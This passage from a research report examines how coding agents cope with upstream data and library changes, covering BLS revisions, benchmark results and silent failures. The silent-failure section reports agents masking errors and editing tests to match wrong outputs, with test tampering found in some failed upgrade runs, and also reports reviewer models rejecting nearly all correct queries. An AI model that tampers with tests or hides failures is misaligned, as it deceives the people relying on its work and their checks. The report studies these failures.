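| Unemployment rate | 4.1% | 4.1% | none |

BLS did not revise the official figures for December or earlier months. A program that subtracts December's employment from January's therefore includes a drop of 1.43 million that never happened. The result may not look odd, since employment usually falls after the holidays. Someone who checked only the total population or the unemployment rate would see nothing unusual, but Asian employment would appear to jump by 7% in one month.

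A government shutdown also delayed the population estimates, so BLS first published January's figures with the old weights and replaced them on March 6. A program that downloads each month once and adds it to a stored table would still have the original January figures, so its series would break between January and February, a month later than the official one. An agent that read BLS's explanation and adjusted everything up to December would leave January on the old weights.

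BLS provides a way to convert the main series in BLS's *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects*:

converted figure = official figure × population ratio × composition factor

The population ratio is the new population estimate for a month divided by the old one. The composition factor accounts for the different mix of people, and BLS calculates it once for each series, from December 2025. For employment in that month, the formula gives

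163.720 million × 0.99916 × 0.99209 ≈ 162.29 million

The converted figures for December are correct by construction. Those for earlier months are approximate, because BLS assumes that the change in the mix of people had the same effect in every month since April 2020. BLS has not produced converted series for racial groups, and it warns against combining the converted figures with official ones from before April 2020. The new series replace a set that BLS published in 2025, so code that uses the 2025 conversion is also out of date.

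### A new meaning for "active users"

Definitions also change inside companies, often with less documentation. Segner and Gavish (2026), in *Has AI-Assisted Coding Made Data Quality Better or Worse?*, describe a product team that used to count users as active only if their subscription had the status `active`. The team later included users on a trial or in a grace period, but the SQL downstream kept the old rule:

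```
CASE
  WHEN status = 'active' THEN 'paid_member'
  ELSE 'inactive'
END
```

The query therefore classified trial and grace-period users as inactive, even though they were using the product. Adding both statuses to the first condition, the obvious repair, would count trial users as paid members.

Suppose 1,000 users have the status `active`, 80 are in a grace period after a missed payment, and 120 are on a free trial. The old query counts 1,000 paid members and 200 inactive users. If the query is changed to count both other groups as paid, the total rises to 1,200 paid members, including 120 who have never paid. A separate category for trials would fix that. Someone at the company would still have to decide whether the 80 users in the grace period are paid members, and the finance and product teams may disagree.

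The example comes from a review of 1,000 investigations of data problems in one month at customers of Monte Carlo, which sells data monitoring software. Segner and Gavish report that code caused roughly 10% of the problems, but they write that the review is not fully scientific and that 10% is probably too low, since what Monte Carlo finds depends on which systems a customer has connected. The other problems include system failures as well as definition changes, and Segner and Gavish don't report how many were definition changes. Monte Carlo also has a commercial interest in showing that better code leaves most data problems unsolved.

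### What an agent would need

To handle such changes, an agent needs access to the publisher's notices. The Census Bureau published its proposal for Connecticut in December 2020, about two years before the first data with the new codes, so an agent that looked for it would have had plenty of warning. Connecting a notice with the right program is harder. For the employment figures, one of the notices was BLS's *January 2026 CPS estimates will be revised to incorporate updated population controls*. To see its relevance, an agent has to know that CPS is the survey behind its employment column and that population controls determine the weights.

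A summary from another AI system is a poor substitute for the notice. In a July 2026 article, the OECD, an intergovernmental organization that publishes economic statistics, warns that reference periods, revision footnotes and methodological notes can get lost when people obtain official figures through chatbots. It adds that discontinued or replaced series can keep circulating. As evidence, it cites a study by Thelwall and colleagues in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research papers 30 times each and never mentioned a retraction. That study concerned papers rather than statistics, and the OECD does not measure how often footnotes disappear, but an agent that takes a number from a search summary could miss the footnotes and methodological notes too.

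The agent also needs a record of the definition that the code assumes. In many companies this information is scattered. *Living Context Graphs* (2026) locates it in dashboards, analysts' queries and employees' unwritten knowledge, and warns that an agent with access to every column but none of this context gives confident wrong answers. For the employment program, a useful record could be short:

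```
field:     employed
source:    BLS household survey
basis:     population estimates from 2024
covers:    January to December 2025
used for:  monthly change in employment
```

An agent that read about the new weights could search such records for affected programs. The record for Census population figures should include the release year, because the Census Bureau revises the whole series back to the last census with each annual release. It advises users to compare years only within one release.

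Software can compare two recorded definitions, but it is less reliable at identifying which differences matter. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) tested this on 43 pairs of definitions. One method compared hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever the text does. It flagged all 43 pairs, including 15 that differed only in a threshold, which the researchers counted as false alarms. Another method compared only the columns each definition used. It ignored the threshold changes but missed all eight pairs in which "and" had become "or". Treating threshold changes as harmless is also questionable, because changing "active in the last 30 days" to "active in the last 60 days" could considerably increase a company's count of active users.

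Once the agent understands the change, it has to choose between converting the old data, splitting the series and asking a person. A reasonable rule would be:

| Action | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Convert | An exact link between old and new exists | Building Connecticut's regions from its towns |
| Split the series and mark the break | No reliable link exists | Employment by race over several years |
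| Ask | The right answer depends on the purpose | Grace-period users as paid members |

BLS's formula falls between the first two. It is good enough for a chart with an explanatory note, but its results should not replace the official figures in a stored table. An agent that splits a series can still make some comparisons across the break, such as January with the recalculated December, even for racial groups.

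A single release may require more than one of these actions. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) describes three changes to the euro area's consumer price index in January 2026. The year in which the index equals 100 moved from 2015 to 2025, the index adopted a new classification of goods and services, and Bulgaria joined the euro area.

The new base year allows an exact conversion. If the index averaged 128 in 2025 on the old scale, dividing every old value by 1.28 converts it to the new scale. A program that skipped this step and added new values to its old table would show prices falling by about 22%. Categories that the new classification split or merged may need a break marked in the series. How to treat Bulgaria depends on the user, since some want the euro area as it is now and others want the same countries throughout.

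### Evidence from tests of models

No published benchmark appears to test whether a coding agent finds a notice of a changed definition and adapts the code. Kothari tested late, repeated and out-of-order data. Fan and colleagues' main test of stale instructions covered eight types of change, but not changed definitions. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) tests whether agents can retrieve the right figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. It treats an error-free run as weak evidence of success, because a program that picks total population instead of the labor force also returns a plausible number.

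The closest test is in *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 32 pairs of old and new versions of a business definition. In some pairs, the new version counted refunds in the month of the original sale instead of the month of the refund. Six pairs were controls in which nothing relevant changed. Two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 12B, wrote a query for each version. The researchers ran the queries on hundreds of small artificial databases and compared the results with the definitions.

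Of the 64 queries written for the old definitions, 56 failed under the new ones. That count overstates the effect of the change, because many queries were wrong from the start. Of all 128 queries, 88 failed under the definitions they were written for. In an earlier pilot, the most common mistake was subtracting an empty refund total, which made the query report zero whenever there were no refunds.

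Of the 144 failures, 63 still gave the right answer on the current data. Suppose a shop sells something for 100 dollars in January. Until there is a refund, January sales are 100 dollars under both definitions. If the customer gets 20 dollars back in February, January sales stay at 100 under the old definition and fall to 80 under the new one. An agent that tested the old query before the refund would conclude that the query met the new definition. Zhu and colleagues caught 137 of the 144 failures by running each query on eight databases, most of them chosen to expose such differences. This check rejected none of the 36 queries that had passed every test.

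In the pilot, the researchers also asked the same two models to review queries against the definition. With the first set of instructions, the models rejected almost every query, including 29 of the 33 correct ones for one model and 32 for the other. When given stricter instructions and the query's current result, gpt-oss-20b wrongly rejected only one correct query but missed 36 of the 104 faulty ones. Both models are much weaker than current coding agents, so these failure rates probably don't apply to those agents. But the task was easier than maintaining a pipeline in one important way, because the researchers gave the models the definition to apply, while an agent would first have to discover that it had changed.

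## Maintaining the same code through many changes

A program that stays in use for years goes through many upstream changes, and each repair starts from the code that the last one left behind. One successful repair is therefore weak evidence about a year of maintenance. Suppose an agent makes one repair a month and gets each one right with the same probability, regardless of how the others went. The chance that all 12 are right is that probability multiplied by itself 12 times:

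| Success rate per repair | Chance that all 12 are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 28% |
| 95% | 54% |
| 97% | 69% |
| 99% | 89% |

Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% by September 2026 on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which measures single bug fixes. With 12 repairs a year at that success rate, nearly a third of programs would still get at least one faulty repair within the year. At the earlier estimate of a 7% failure rate for library updates, 12 updates would all succeed about 42% of the time.

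Real repairs are not independent, partly because some projects are harder than others. If an agent succeeds at every repair on half of its projects and at 80% of repairs on the rest, its average success rate is 90%, but 53% of the projects get through the year without a fault, rather than the 28% expected if each repair had an independent 90% chance of success.

The other reason is that a fault stays in the code until someone removes it, so the first fault does more harm. With a 90% success rate, the program would be right in 10.8 months of the year on average if each bad repair spoiled only its own month. If nobody noticed the faults and they stayed, it would be right in only 6.5.

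An inherited fault can also mislead the agent making the next repair. In the shop example, suppose an agent handles the split of `amount` by adding up only the card payments, so the program reports 440 dollars instead of 480. A month later, the payment company renames `card_amount`. An agent that checks new queries against the old results will accept a query that returns 440 and reject the correct one.

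Several benchmarks from 2026 test agents on a series of changes to the same code. In all of them, the agent receives a description of each change and is tested on whether it can make the change and keep the rest of the code working over many rounds. These benchmarks do not measure whether the agent can cope with an unannounced change in a library or data source.

### Chains of package releases

SWE-Chain (Lam et al., May 2026) contains 155 upgrades across 12 chains of releases from nine Python packages, including Flask and pytest. Acting as the package's maintainer, the agent receives the code of one release and written requirements for the next, which it must then write. It starts each later upgrade in a new session, from the code it wrote for the previous one. It cannot search the web or install packages, and the researchers remove the package's tests.

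After each upgrade, the researchers run the tests of the official release. If the code has errors that stop tests from running, such as a failed import, the agent gets an error report and one chance to fix it. Two measures summarize the results:

recall = new tests passed / all new tests

precision = new tests passed / (new tests passed + old tests broken)

Here a new test is one that the official code passes only after the upgrade, and all other tests are old. Suppose a release has 100 new tests and 2,000 old ones, and the agent passes 60 new tests but breaks 15 old ones. Its recall, which the paper calls "resolving", is 60 / 100 = 60%. Its precision is 60 / (60 + 15) = 80%, although more than 99% of the old tests still pass. The F1 score, which combines recall and precision, is about 69%.

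| Model | Harness | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 60.8% | 80.6% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 57.5% | 80.1% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex | 51.8% | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 47.5% | 72.2% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 44.3% | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenCode | 43.4% | 63.8% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 39.8% | 66.5% | 45.9% |
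| GLM-5.1 | OpenCode | 38.1% | 49.9% | 40.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | OpenCode | 20.2% | 34.2% | 21.2% |

The best agent left about 40% of the new behavior unfinished and broke roughly one old test for every four new ones it passed. Precision understates how long faults last, because a broken test counts against the agent only at the upgrade where it breaks, even if it is still failing five releases later.

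Without the single chance to fix errors, average precision fell from 65.4% to 54.0% and average recall from 44.8% to 39.7%. Average recall also varied widely between packages, from 23.3% on the hardest chain to 68.5% on the easiest.

The agents depended heavily on well-written requirements. GPT-5.4 had drafted these from the release notes and the official code changes, and they specified what the upgrade should do and what it should leave alone. On one pytest chain, Lam and colleagues replaced them with the raw release notes and linked GitHub discussions. Claude Opus 4.7's precision fell from 88.1% to 8.9%, meaning it broke about ten old tests for every new one it passed. GPT-5.5's fell from 92.1% to 9.9%. One early mistake can break hundreds of tests, so figures from a single chain are unreliable, but the drop was similar for both models. Maintainers seldom get requirements this careful,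 so the main results probably overstate how well the agents would do in practice.

### Rounds of work toward a later version

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project and aims at a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes) away. The agents get up to 20 rounds to make the later version's tests pass, rather than repeating those 71 commits. In each round, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent edits the code to meet them.

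After each round, the researchers calculate how much of the gap between the two versions the agents have closed:

a = (tests passing now − tests passing at the start) / (tests passing in the later version − tests passing at the start)

If fewer tests pass than at the start, they divide by the starting number instead, so breaking every test that originally passed gives −1. The final score, EvoScore, is a weighted average over the rounds:

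EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

Here i is the round number, and γ (gamma) sets how much more the later rounds count. Suppose one agent has closed 20%, 50% and 80% of the gap after three rounds, while another reaches 80% in the first round and then falls to 50% and 20%. With γ = 1, both score 0.50. With γ = 2, the rounds have weights of 2, 4 and 8, and the scores are 0.63 and 0.37. The idea is that untidy early edits make later work harder, so an agent that made them should do worse in the rounds that count most.

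A later version of the study covers 20 models from eight providers. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same provider, and the Claude Opus models led. But most models got through fewer than 25% of tasks without breaking a working test. Only two models, both Claude Opus, did so on more than half.

Those low rates could occur even if each round were fairly reliable. If a model used all 20 rounds and the rounds were independent, a 93% chance of breaking nothing in each round would give a 25% chance of breaking nothing overall. The rules also made regressions more likely, because neither agent could run the tests. In normal use, an agent could run them and catch some of these faults before finishing.

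Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, which is too close to half to establish a general trend. The paper suggests that regressions may increase because agents solve the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones, so an increase could occur without inherited faults.

SWE-CI has little bearing on upgrades, since the researchers chose periods in which each project's dependencies stayed the same.

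### New functions and accumulating regressions

The effect of inherited code is clearest when the same agent does the same work from two starting points. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with a benchmark first released as EvoClaw. The benchmark groups the commits of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development such as a new feature. The agent either started every milestone from the project's official code or kept building on its own earlier code.

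Scores were above 80% when agents started from the official code, but no higher than 38.0% when they built on their own. Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenHands harness achieved that best result. The drop was largest on scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. These are some of the results for agents building on their own code:

| Model | Harness | Recall | Precision | Milestones fully completed |
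|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 56.3% | 37.8% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex | 49.7% | 27.8% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 47.6% | 29.6% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI | 32.7% | 25.5% | 13.4% |

The low precision figures probably make the code look worse than it was. An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,200 old ones. An agent that passed all 17 new tests and broke 34 old ones would have a precision of about a third, even though 99.5% of the old tests still passed.

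Agents kept adding requested functions at a nearly steady rate until the end of each project, but their cumulative precision soon stopped rising. Deng and Chen explain in *EvoClaw* that agents repair some earlier mistakes, but new regressions accumulate faster. They project that Claude Opus 4.6's score would level off at about 45%. That number is a rough guess, because the type of curve they fitted always levels off and no project had more than 23 milestones.

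Deng and colleagues also followed individual tests after they broke. With Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, failures inherited from earlier milestones and tests that could no longer run made up a growing share of the problems as a project went on. This is direct evidence that the steps are not independent. Agents that kept editing the same files without running tests had the lowest scores, although weaker models may be more likely to work that way.

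Some of the drop may not come from faults in the code. Sobal, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *StaminaBench* that an agent's code can be correct yet drift so far from the official version that the official tests no longer fit it. DEPBENCH had a similar problem in the GitLab upgrade, where a held-out test accepted only the number type the developers had chosen. Such differences can accumulate as an agent keeps building on its own code.

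### Testing only what the program does

A benchmark can avoid this problem by checking a program's outputs and ignoring how its code works. *SlopCodeBench* does this with 36 problems, in which an agent writes a program from scratch and then extends it several times. There are 196 stages in all, and the agent never sees the tests. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* includes newer models than the other benchmarks:

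| Model | Stage's core tests passed | All of the stage's own tests passed | This stage and all earlier ones solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 28.1% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.9% | 32.1% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72.4% | 27.6% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.7% | 17.3% | 9.2% |

All six models ran in Codex or Claude Code, and the last column of the table gives each model's best result. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 stages without having failed an earlier one, only three more than the older GPT-5.5. About half of the stages whose own tests GPT-6 Astra passed came after a stage it had failed. The models usually got the main functionality right but missed less common cases.

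*SlopCodeBench* (2026) reports that instructions about code quality improved the first version of a program but did not stop the code from deteriorating as the agent extended it. Repetition and overly complex functions also built up faster in the agent's code than in a sample of Python projects maintained by humans.

More precise test feedback helped far more in StaminaBench, a benchmark by Sobal and colleagues. An agent builds a web server that stores and returns data, then receives up to 100 rounds of changes to the data schema, such as new fields, renamed tables and new links between tables. The run ends at the first round the agent cannot get right. Without feedback, none of the seven open-weight models tested lasted much beyond six rounds on average.

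GLM-5, the strongest of them, averaged 4.5 rounds in the OpenCode harness without feedback. With detailed error messages from failed tests and two retries, it averaged 57. If the chance of success were the same in every round, this would correspond to a rise from about 82% to 99% per round, given that runs stop after 100 rounds. When it had two retries but was told only that something had failed, it averaged 10.7 rounds.

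A common mistake was to allow empty values in a field that the instructions required to be filled. The server keeps running anyway, so the agent learns of the mistake only if a test includes an empty value.

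## How wrong results go unnoticed

An agent that repairs a broken program usually has to make it run again. After some of the easiest edits, the program runs without an error but still gives a wrong result.

### Five ways to remove the error but not the fault

The nightly sales program, whose correct total is 480 dollars, can illustrate all five. An agent can stop a program from crashing by catching the error and continuing with a default value:

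```
try:
    orders = get_table("orders", shop=7)
except Exception:
    orders = []
```

If the download fails for any reason, the program now counts shop 7's sales as zero, and the total falls to 300. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) gives a similar example of a function that fails to save a record, logs a warning and still returns the status "ok".

An agent can also supply a missing column itself. After the payment company renames `amount`, this code lets the program continue:

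```
if "amount" not in orders.columns:
    orders["amount"] = float("nan")   # an empty value
```

The pandas library skips empty values when it adds up a column, so a column with only empty values adds up to zero. Someone would probably notice a total of zero, but if only some of the data deliveries lack the column, the average of the remaining amounts looks normal.

A third way is to choose a plausible but wrong field, as Spotify's agent often did when its instructions left a mapping out:

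```
total = sum(joined["card_amount"])    # 440, not 480
```

The fourth is a wrapper, a small function around a library call, that restores behavior the maintainers removed on purpose. Suppose the download library used to include cancelled orders by mistake, and a new version leaves them out:

```
def get_orders(day):
    return fetch_table("orders", day, include_cancelled=True)
```

The old tests pass again, but the report still counts cancelled orders as sales. GPT-5.5 did much the same in the Gremlin upgrade. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists a related case in which an agent added wrappers for deprecated code instead of updating the function.

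Finally, the agent can edit the test to agree with the code:

```
- assert total_sales("2026-03-01") == 480
+ assert total_sales("2026-03-01") == 440
```

Many upgrades do require new expected values, but Luo and colleagues found test tampering in 5.6% of failed upgrade runs.

### How many failures are silent

In data analysis, most failures seem to be silent. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran the DS-STAR agent with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,054 tasks. Of the 580 runs that scored zero, 405 (69.8%) returned a normal-looking but wrong result. In one, the agent tried to put two top-five lists side by side but matched each row of one list with every row of the other, producing a tidy table of 25 rows. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a program read the first row of data as column names. The merge that followed made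 the table 260 times too large without raising an error.

Errors caused by interface changes can be easier to notice. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) changed the interfaces of tools that a model had been calling correctly. This led to 67 faulty calls on two benchmarks, 65 of which were invalid or incomplete in ways that an automatic checker could detect.

### Pipelines that are right only once

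The most detailed evidence comes from *ArrivalBench* (Kothari, October 2026), which argues that pipelines written by agents are correct when they first run but go wrong as more data arrive.

Data from outside do not always arrive once and in order. The payment company may send Monday's orders again after a network fault, or deliver one of them a day late. Here are two simple ways to keep a daily total:

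```
-- A: add each delivery to the stored total
UPDATE daily_sales SET total = total + delivered
WHERE day = 'Monday';

-- B: replace the stored total
UPDATE daily_sales SET total = delivered
WHERE day = 'Monday';
```

Both work on a single complete delivery, and each fails under a different condition:

| What arrives | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|
| All four orders, once | 480 | 480 |
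| All four orders, twice | 960 | 480 |
| Three orders, then the 60-dollar order from shop 12 a day later | 480 | 60 |

A pipeline that stores each order under its order number, ignores repeats and recalculates the total from the stored orders gets all three right.

In each of the 40 tasks in *ArrivalBench*, the agent writes a single SQL script for a pipeline that must keep a table up to date from a fixed log of events. The instructions state that the script will run once per delivery and that the database keeps its contents between deliveries. The agent has up to three attempts to pass an ordinary test, which loads the whole log in one delivery.

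Kothari then simulates the passage of time by splitting the same log into several deliveries and running the finished script on each in turn. In some delivery schedules, events arrive late or out of order. In others, events arrive twice, the script crashes halfway and restarts, or a block of old data is redelivered. A few add a new column. Since the underlying events never change, the final table should always match one calculated from the complete log. A mismatch counts as a silent failure, and an error message counts as a loud one.

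Eleven models each wrote five pipelines per task. In the table below, the overall silent failure rate covers pipelines that passed the ordinary test and did not crash. The last two columns give each model's rate on the ordering problem and the repetition problem it handled worst.

| Model | Passed the ordinary test | Silent failure, overall | Silent failure, ordering | Silent failure, repetition |
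|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 35.2% | 1.3% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0% | 45.3% | 3.7% | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100.0% | 48.2% | 1.1% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 14.9% | 48.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 52.2% | 21.3% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.9% | 52.4% | 22.4% | 49.8% |
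| Gemma 4 26B | 99.5% | 54.7% | 3.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 99.2% | 73.7% | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Codestral | 86.0% | 79.2% | 65.7% | 66.6% |

The models score almost the same on the ordinary test, but their silent failure rates range from 7.0% to 79.2%. Most of them can handle late or out-of-order data but count repeated data twice. When Kothari repeated the whole experiment, no model's rate changed by more than 5.9 percentage points, and mostly the same tasks failed. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 could still be due to chance.

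The prompt may have made these failures more likely. It told the agents that the test would load everything in one batch, which gave them little reason to guard against a second delivery. Kothari argues that real requests don't mention repeated deliveries either. That is often true, but a company's standing instructions to its agents might mention them.

Kothari wrote all 40 tasks alone, and every pipeline ran on one database engine, DuckDB, so other tasks or engines could give different rates. The finding that schema changes cause visible failures rests on the two of the 40 tasks that included a new column, and it partly reflects how DuckDB looks up columns. *ArrivalBench* doesn't test changes in what the data mean, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

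### Warnings that turned silent failures into crashes

Kothari also tried two additions to the prompt. The first was a paragraph warning that data might arrive late, twice, out of order or after a crash. The second recommended storing every event and then calculating the table from the stored events, but didn't mention any of these problems.

| Model | Addition to the prompt | Silent failure | Crash or no pipeline | Any failure |
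|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | 52.2% | 30.5% | 67.5% |
| | Warning | 35.1% | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| | Design | 0.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 48.2% | 9.0% | 51.0% |
| | Warning | 10.5% | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| | Design | 54.4% | 14.0% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 16.7% | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| | Warning | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| | Design | 0.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 7.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
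| | Warning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The columns don't add up because the silent failure rate leaves out pipelines that crashed.

The warning removed every silent failure for the two strongest models. With only 40 tasks, though, the true rate of silent failure could still be as high as 7.5%.

After the warning, Sonnet 5's silent failures fell by more than three-quarters, but its crashes rose fourfold. The model often declared the event number a primary key, which makes the database reject a second row with the same number. When an event arrived twice, the pipeline stopped instead of ignoring the repeat. A crash is better than a silent failure because someone will notice it, but the share of pipelines that worked rose only from 49% to 56%.

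The recommended design eliminated Haiku 4.5's measured silent failures but did not help Sonnet 5, and Kothari blames the wording of the prompt. It asked the agent to insert an event only if it was "not already present", and Sonnet 5 often wrote exactly that:

```
INSERT INTO history
SELECT * FROM delivery AS d
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM history AS h
  WHERE h.event_id = d.event_id);
```

This query ignores an event that arrived in an earlier delivery. But if the same event appears twice in one delivery, neither copy is in `history` yet, so the query inserts both. In Kothari's example, revenue comes out as 675 instead of 425, an overstatement of 59%. Of Sonnet 5's 200 pipelines under this prompt, 133 had no protection against repeats within a delivery. When such repeats occurred, 72.2% of those pipelines failed silently and none crashed. Of the 67 pipelines with protection, none failed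 silently and 40.3% crashed.

### Repairs that pass tests but stay insecure

Security flaws are another kind of silent failure, because most tests check only whether a program works. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o-mini, on 150 Python tasks. The agents had to rewrite insecure code securely in some tasks and fix a known vulnerability in a real project in others. The researchers screened the patches that passed the available functional checks, reviewed 252 suspicious ones by hand, and confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 attempts, or about one in six.

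| Category | What the agent did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Left out a protection that the task required | 82 | 48.2% |
| Introduction | Added a flaw that was not there before | 52 | 30.6% |
| Inadequacy | Added a protection that an attacker can get around | 36 | 21.2% |

In the most common pattern, with 42 cases, agents kept a dangerous function call and edited the code around it. In one task, an agent renamed some variables and added a length check but still sent outside input to the command line. The tests passed because they used only harmless input. An agent that leaves an obsolete library call in place after an upgrade makes a similar mistake.

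Introduced flaws included passwords and secret keys written directly into the code. An inadequate protection might look like this:

```
if path.startswith("/data/shop"):
    return open(path).read()
```

The check is meant to limit access to one folder, but it also accepts `/data/shop-private/keys`. Bai and colleagues gave partial protections like this one the highest average risk score of the three categories. Such checks can also mislead a reviewer who assumes they work.

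The one-in-six rate probably doesn't apply to current agents. GPT-4o-mini is several generations old, and the researchers chose tasks to cover many kinds of flaws rather than to represent ordinary work. But a stronger model doesn't fix the underlying problem that functional tests rarely check security.

A library version with a known vulnerability also passes functional tests. Singla and colleagues examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests from 2,807 GitHub repositories. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with an already published vulnerability in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for humans. A safe version existed for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices. The agents' choices were also harder to fix, because 36.8% of them required a major upgrade to reach a safe version, compared with 12.9% of the humans' choices.

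Overall, the agents' pull requests fixed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924, while the humans' fixed 1,975 and introduced 659. The researchers did not match the tasks, which weakens this comparison. The human pull requests changed nearly ten dependencies each on average, and the agents' fewer than two. The humans were probably doing more bulk upgrades, some specifically to remove vulnerabilities. That would raise their number of fixes and might also lower their rate of vulnerable choices.

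### Right answers from the wrong calculation

Even a correct result doesn't prove that the code is right. Suppose a manager at the chain of shops asks which shop has the highest average order, and the agent writes:

```
SELECT shop_id FROM orders
GROUP BY shop_id
ORDER BY SUM(amount) DESC LIMIT 1;   -- should be AVG(amount)
```

Shop 9 has a single order of 240 dollars, which gives it both the highest total and the highest average, so the answer is correct. The next day, shop 9 again has one order of 240 dollars, but shop 7 has five orders of 60 dollars each. The query now returns shop 7, whose total is 300 dollars but whose average is only 60.

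In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) measured how often correct answers come from flawed queries. They say that a computation's record has trace integrity if it shows that the query ran, used real columns and performed the operations the question called for. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote queries for 100 questions from a public benchmark. With the simplest prompt, it answered 20 correctly, but 11 of those answers came from queries that failed this check, for example because they used the wrong join or lacked a filter.

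Some of the 11 rejected queries may have been valid, because the checker compares each query with a reference version and can reject a valid query written another way. With only 20 correct answers, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 31.5% to 76.9%. When the model was asked to write a structured plan before the query, 11 of 24 correct answers had queries that failed the check, which is too close to 11 of 20 to tell whether the plan helped.

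These errors matter for maintenance because an upstream change can expose them. Some faulty queries in Zhu and colleagues' tests still gave the right answer on current data, but could give a wrong one after such a change.

### Why silent failures cost more

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one AI agent system in daily use, reports that silent failures took ten to a hundred times as long to detect as to repair. People reading the system's output found about 70% of them.

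In the meantime, other calculations use the wrong results. If the sales program counted only card payments for 90 nights and missed 40 dollars each night, its stored totals would be 3,600 dollars too low. Monthly averages, sales forecasts and stock orders based on those totals would also be wrong. Correcting the query fixes only future totals, so the team still has to recalculate the old ones, rebuild every table that used them and find out who made decisions based on the results. After a crash, by contrast, the team can often just rerun the program for the missing night.

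*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of twenty requests. Agents that could complete most of the requests separately completed only about half of the chains. They did nearly as well starting from verified agent code as from human code, so the researchers attribute the drop to mistakes that the agents did not notice and then built on.

Silent failures are also easy to undercount. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe a fault that deleted parts of conversations while every request reported success. They found it only because scores on a benchmark they were running dropped without explanation.

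Counting only errors can reward the wrong code. In *ArrivalBench*, Sonnet 5 crashed four times as often with the warning, but more of its pipelines worked. A team that counted only crashes would conclude that the warning had made it worse. An agent that caught every exception and returned a default value would have no crashes, even if its output were wrong.

### Comparisons with human programmers

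Human-written programs also fail silently. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017) examined failures of ordinary software in use and found that 44 of 83 were silent. Silent failures therefore count against agents only if agents produce more of them than human programmers do, or if people are less likely to catch them.

In the most direct comparison of code, Parris scanned 955 files attributed to AI and 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages for patterns that can hide failures. The scan found 0.435 serious warnings per AI file and 0.242 per human file. The largest difference was in exception handling, with 263 warnings in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. Parris suggests that training may cause this, because people rating a model's code penalize a crash more than a quietly wrong result, but the study doesn't test that explanation.

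Some of the warnings may be false alarms, since returning a default is sometimes the right design. Parris built the scanner after noticing these patterns in AI-written code, so it may be less sensitive to the ways people hide failures. In an earlier comparison of 600 files, AI-written and human-written Python code scored about the same. Larger comparisons of code quality, such as *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), count general defects rather than silent failures.

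Kothari compared the models' results with those of four data engineers, who wrote 19 pipelines for five of the *ArrivalBench* tasks from the same instructions. The engineers' silent failure rate was 57.1%, while the models' rates on those tasks ranged from 0.0% to 68.0%. The engineers had more trouble with late and out-of-order data than with repeats, while the models usually had more trouble with repeats. The engineers were unpaid and, unlike the models, got no test results to work from. There were too few usable pipelines to establish which group is more reliable.

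No published study appears to compare how often agents and people deliver wrong results without an error message when given the same upstream changes.

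## What automated checks catch and miss

Most teams put a proposed repair through automated checks before merging it, and some continue checking while they release it. Six kinds are common, and they usually run in this order:

| Check | What goes in | What it can detect | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
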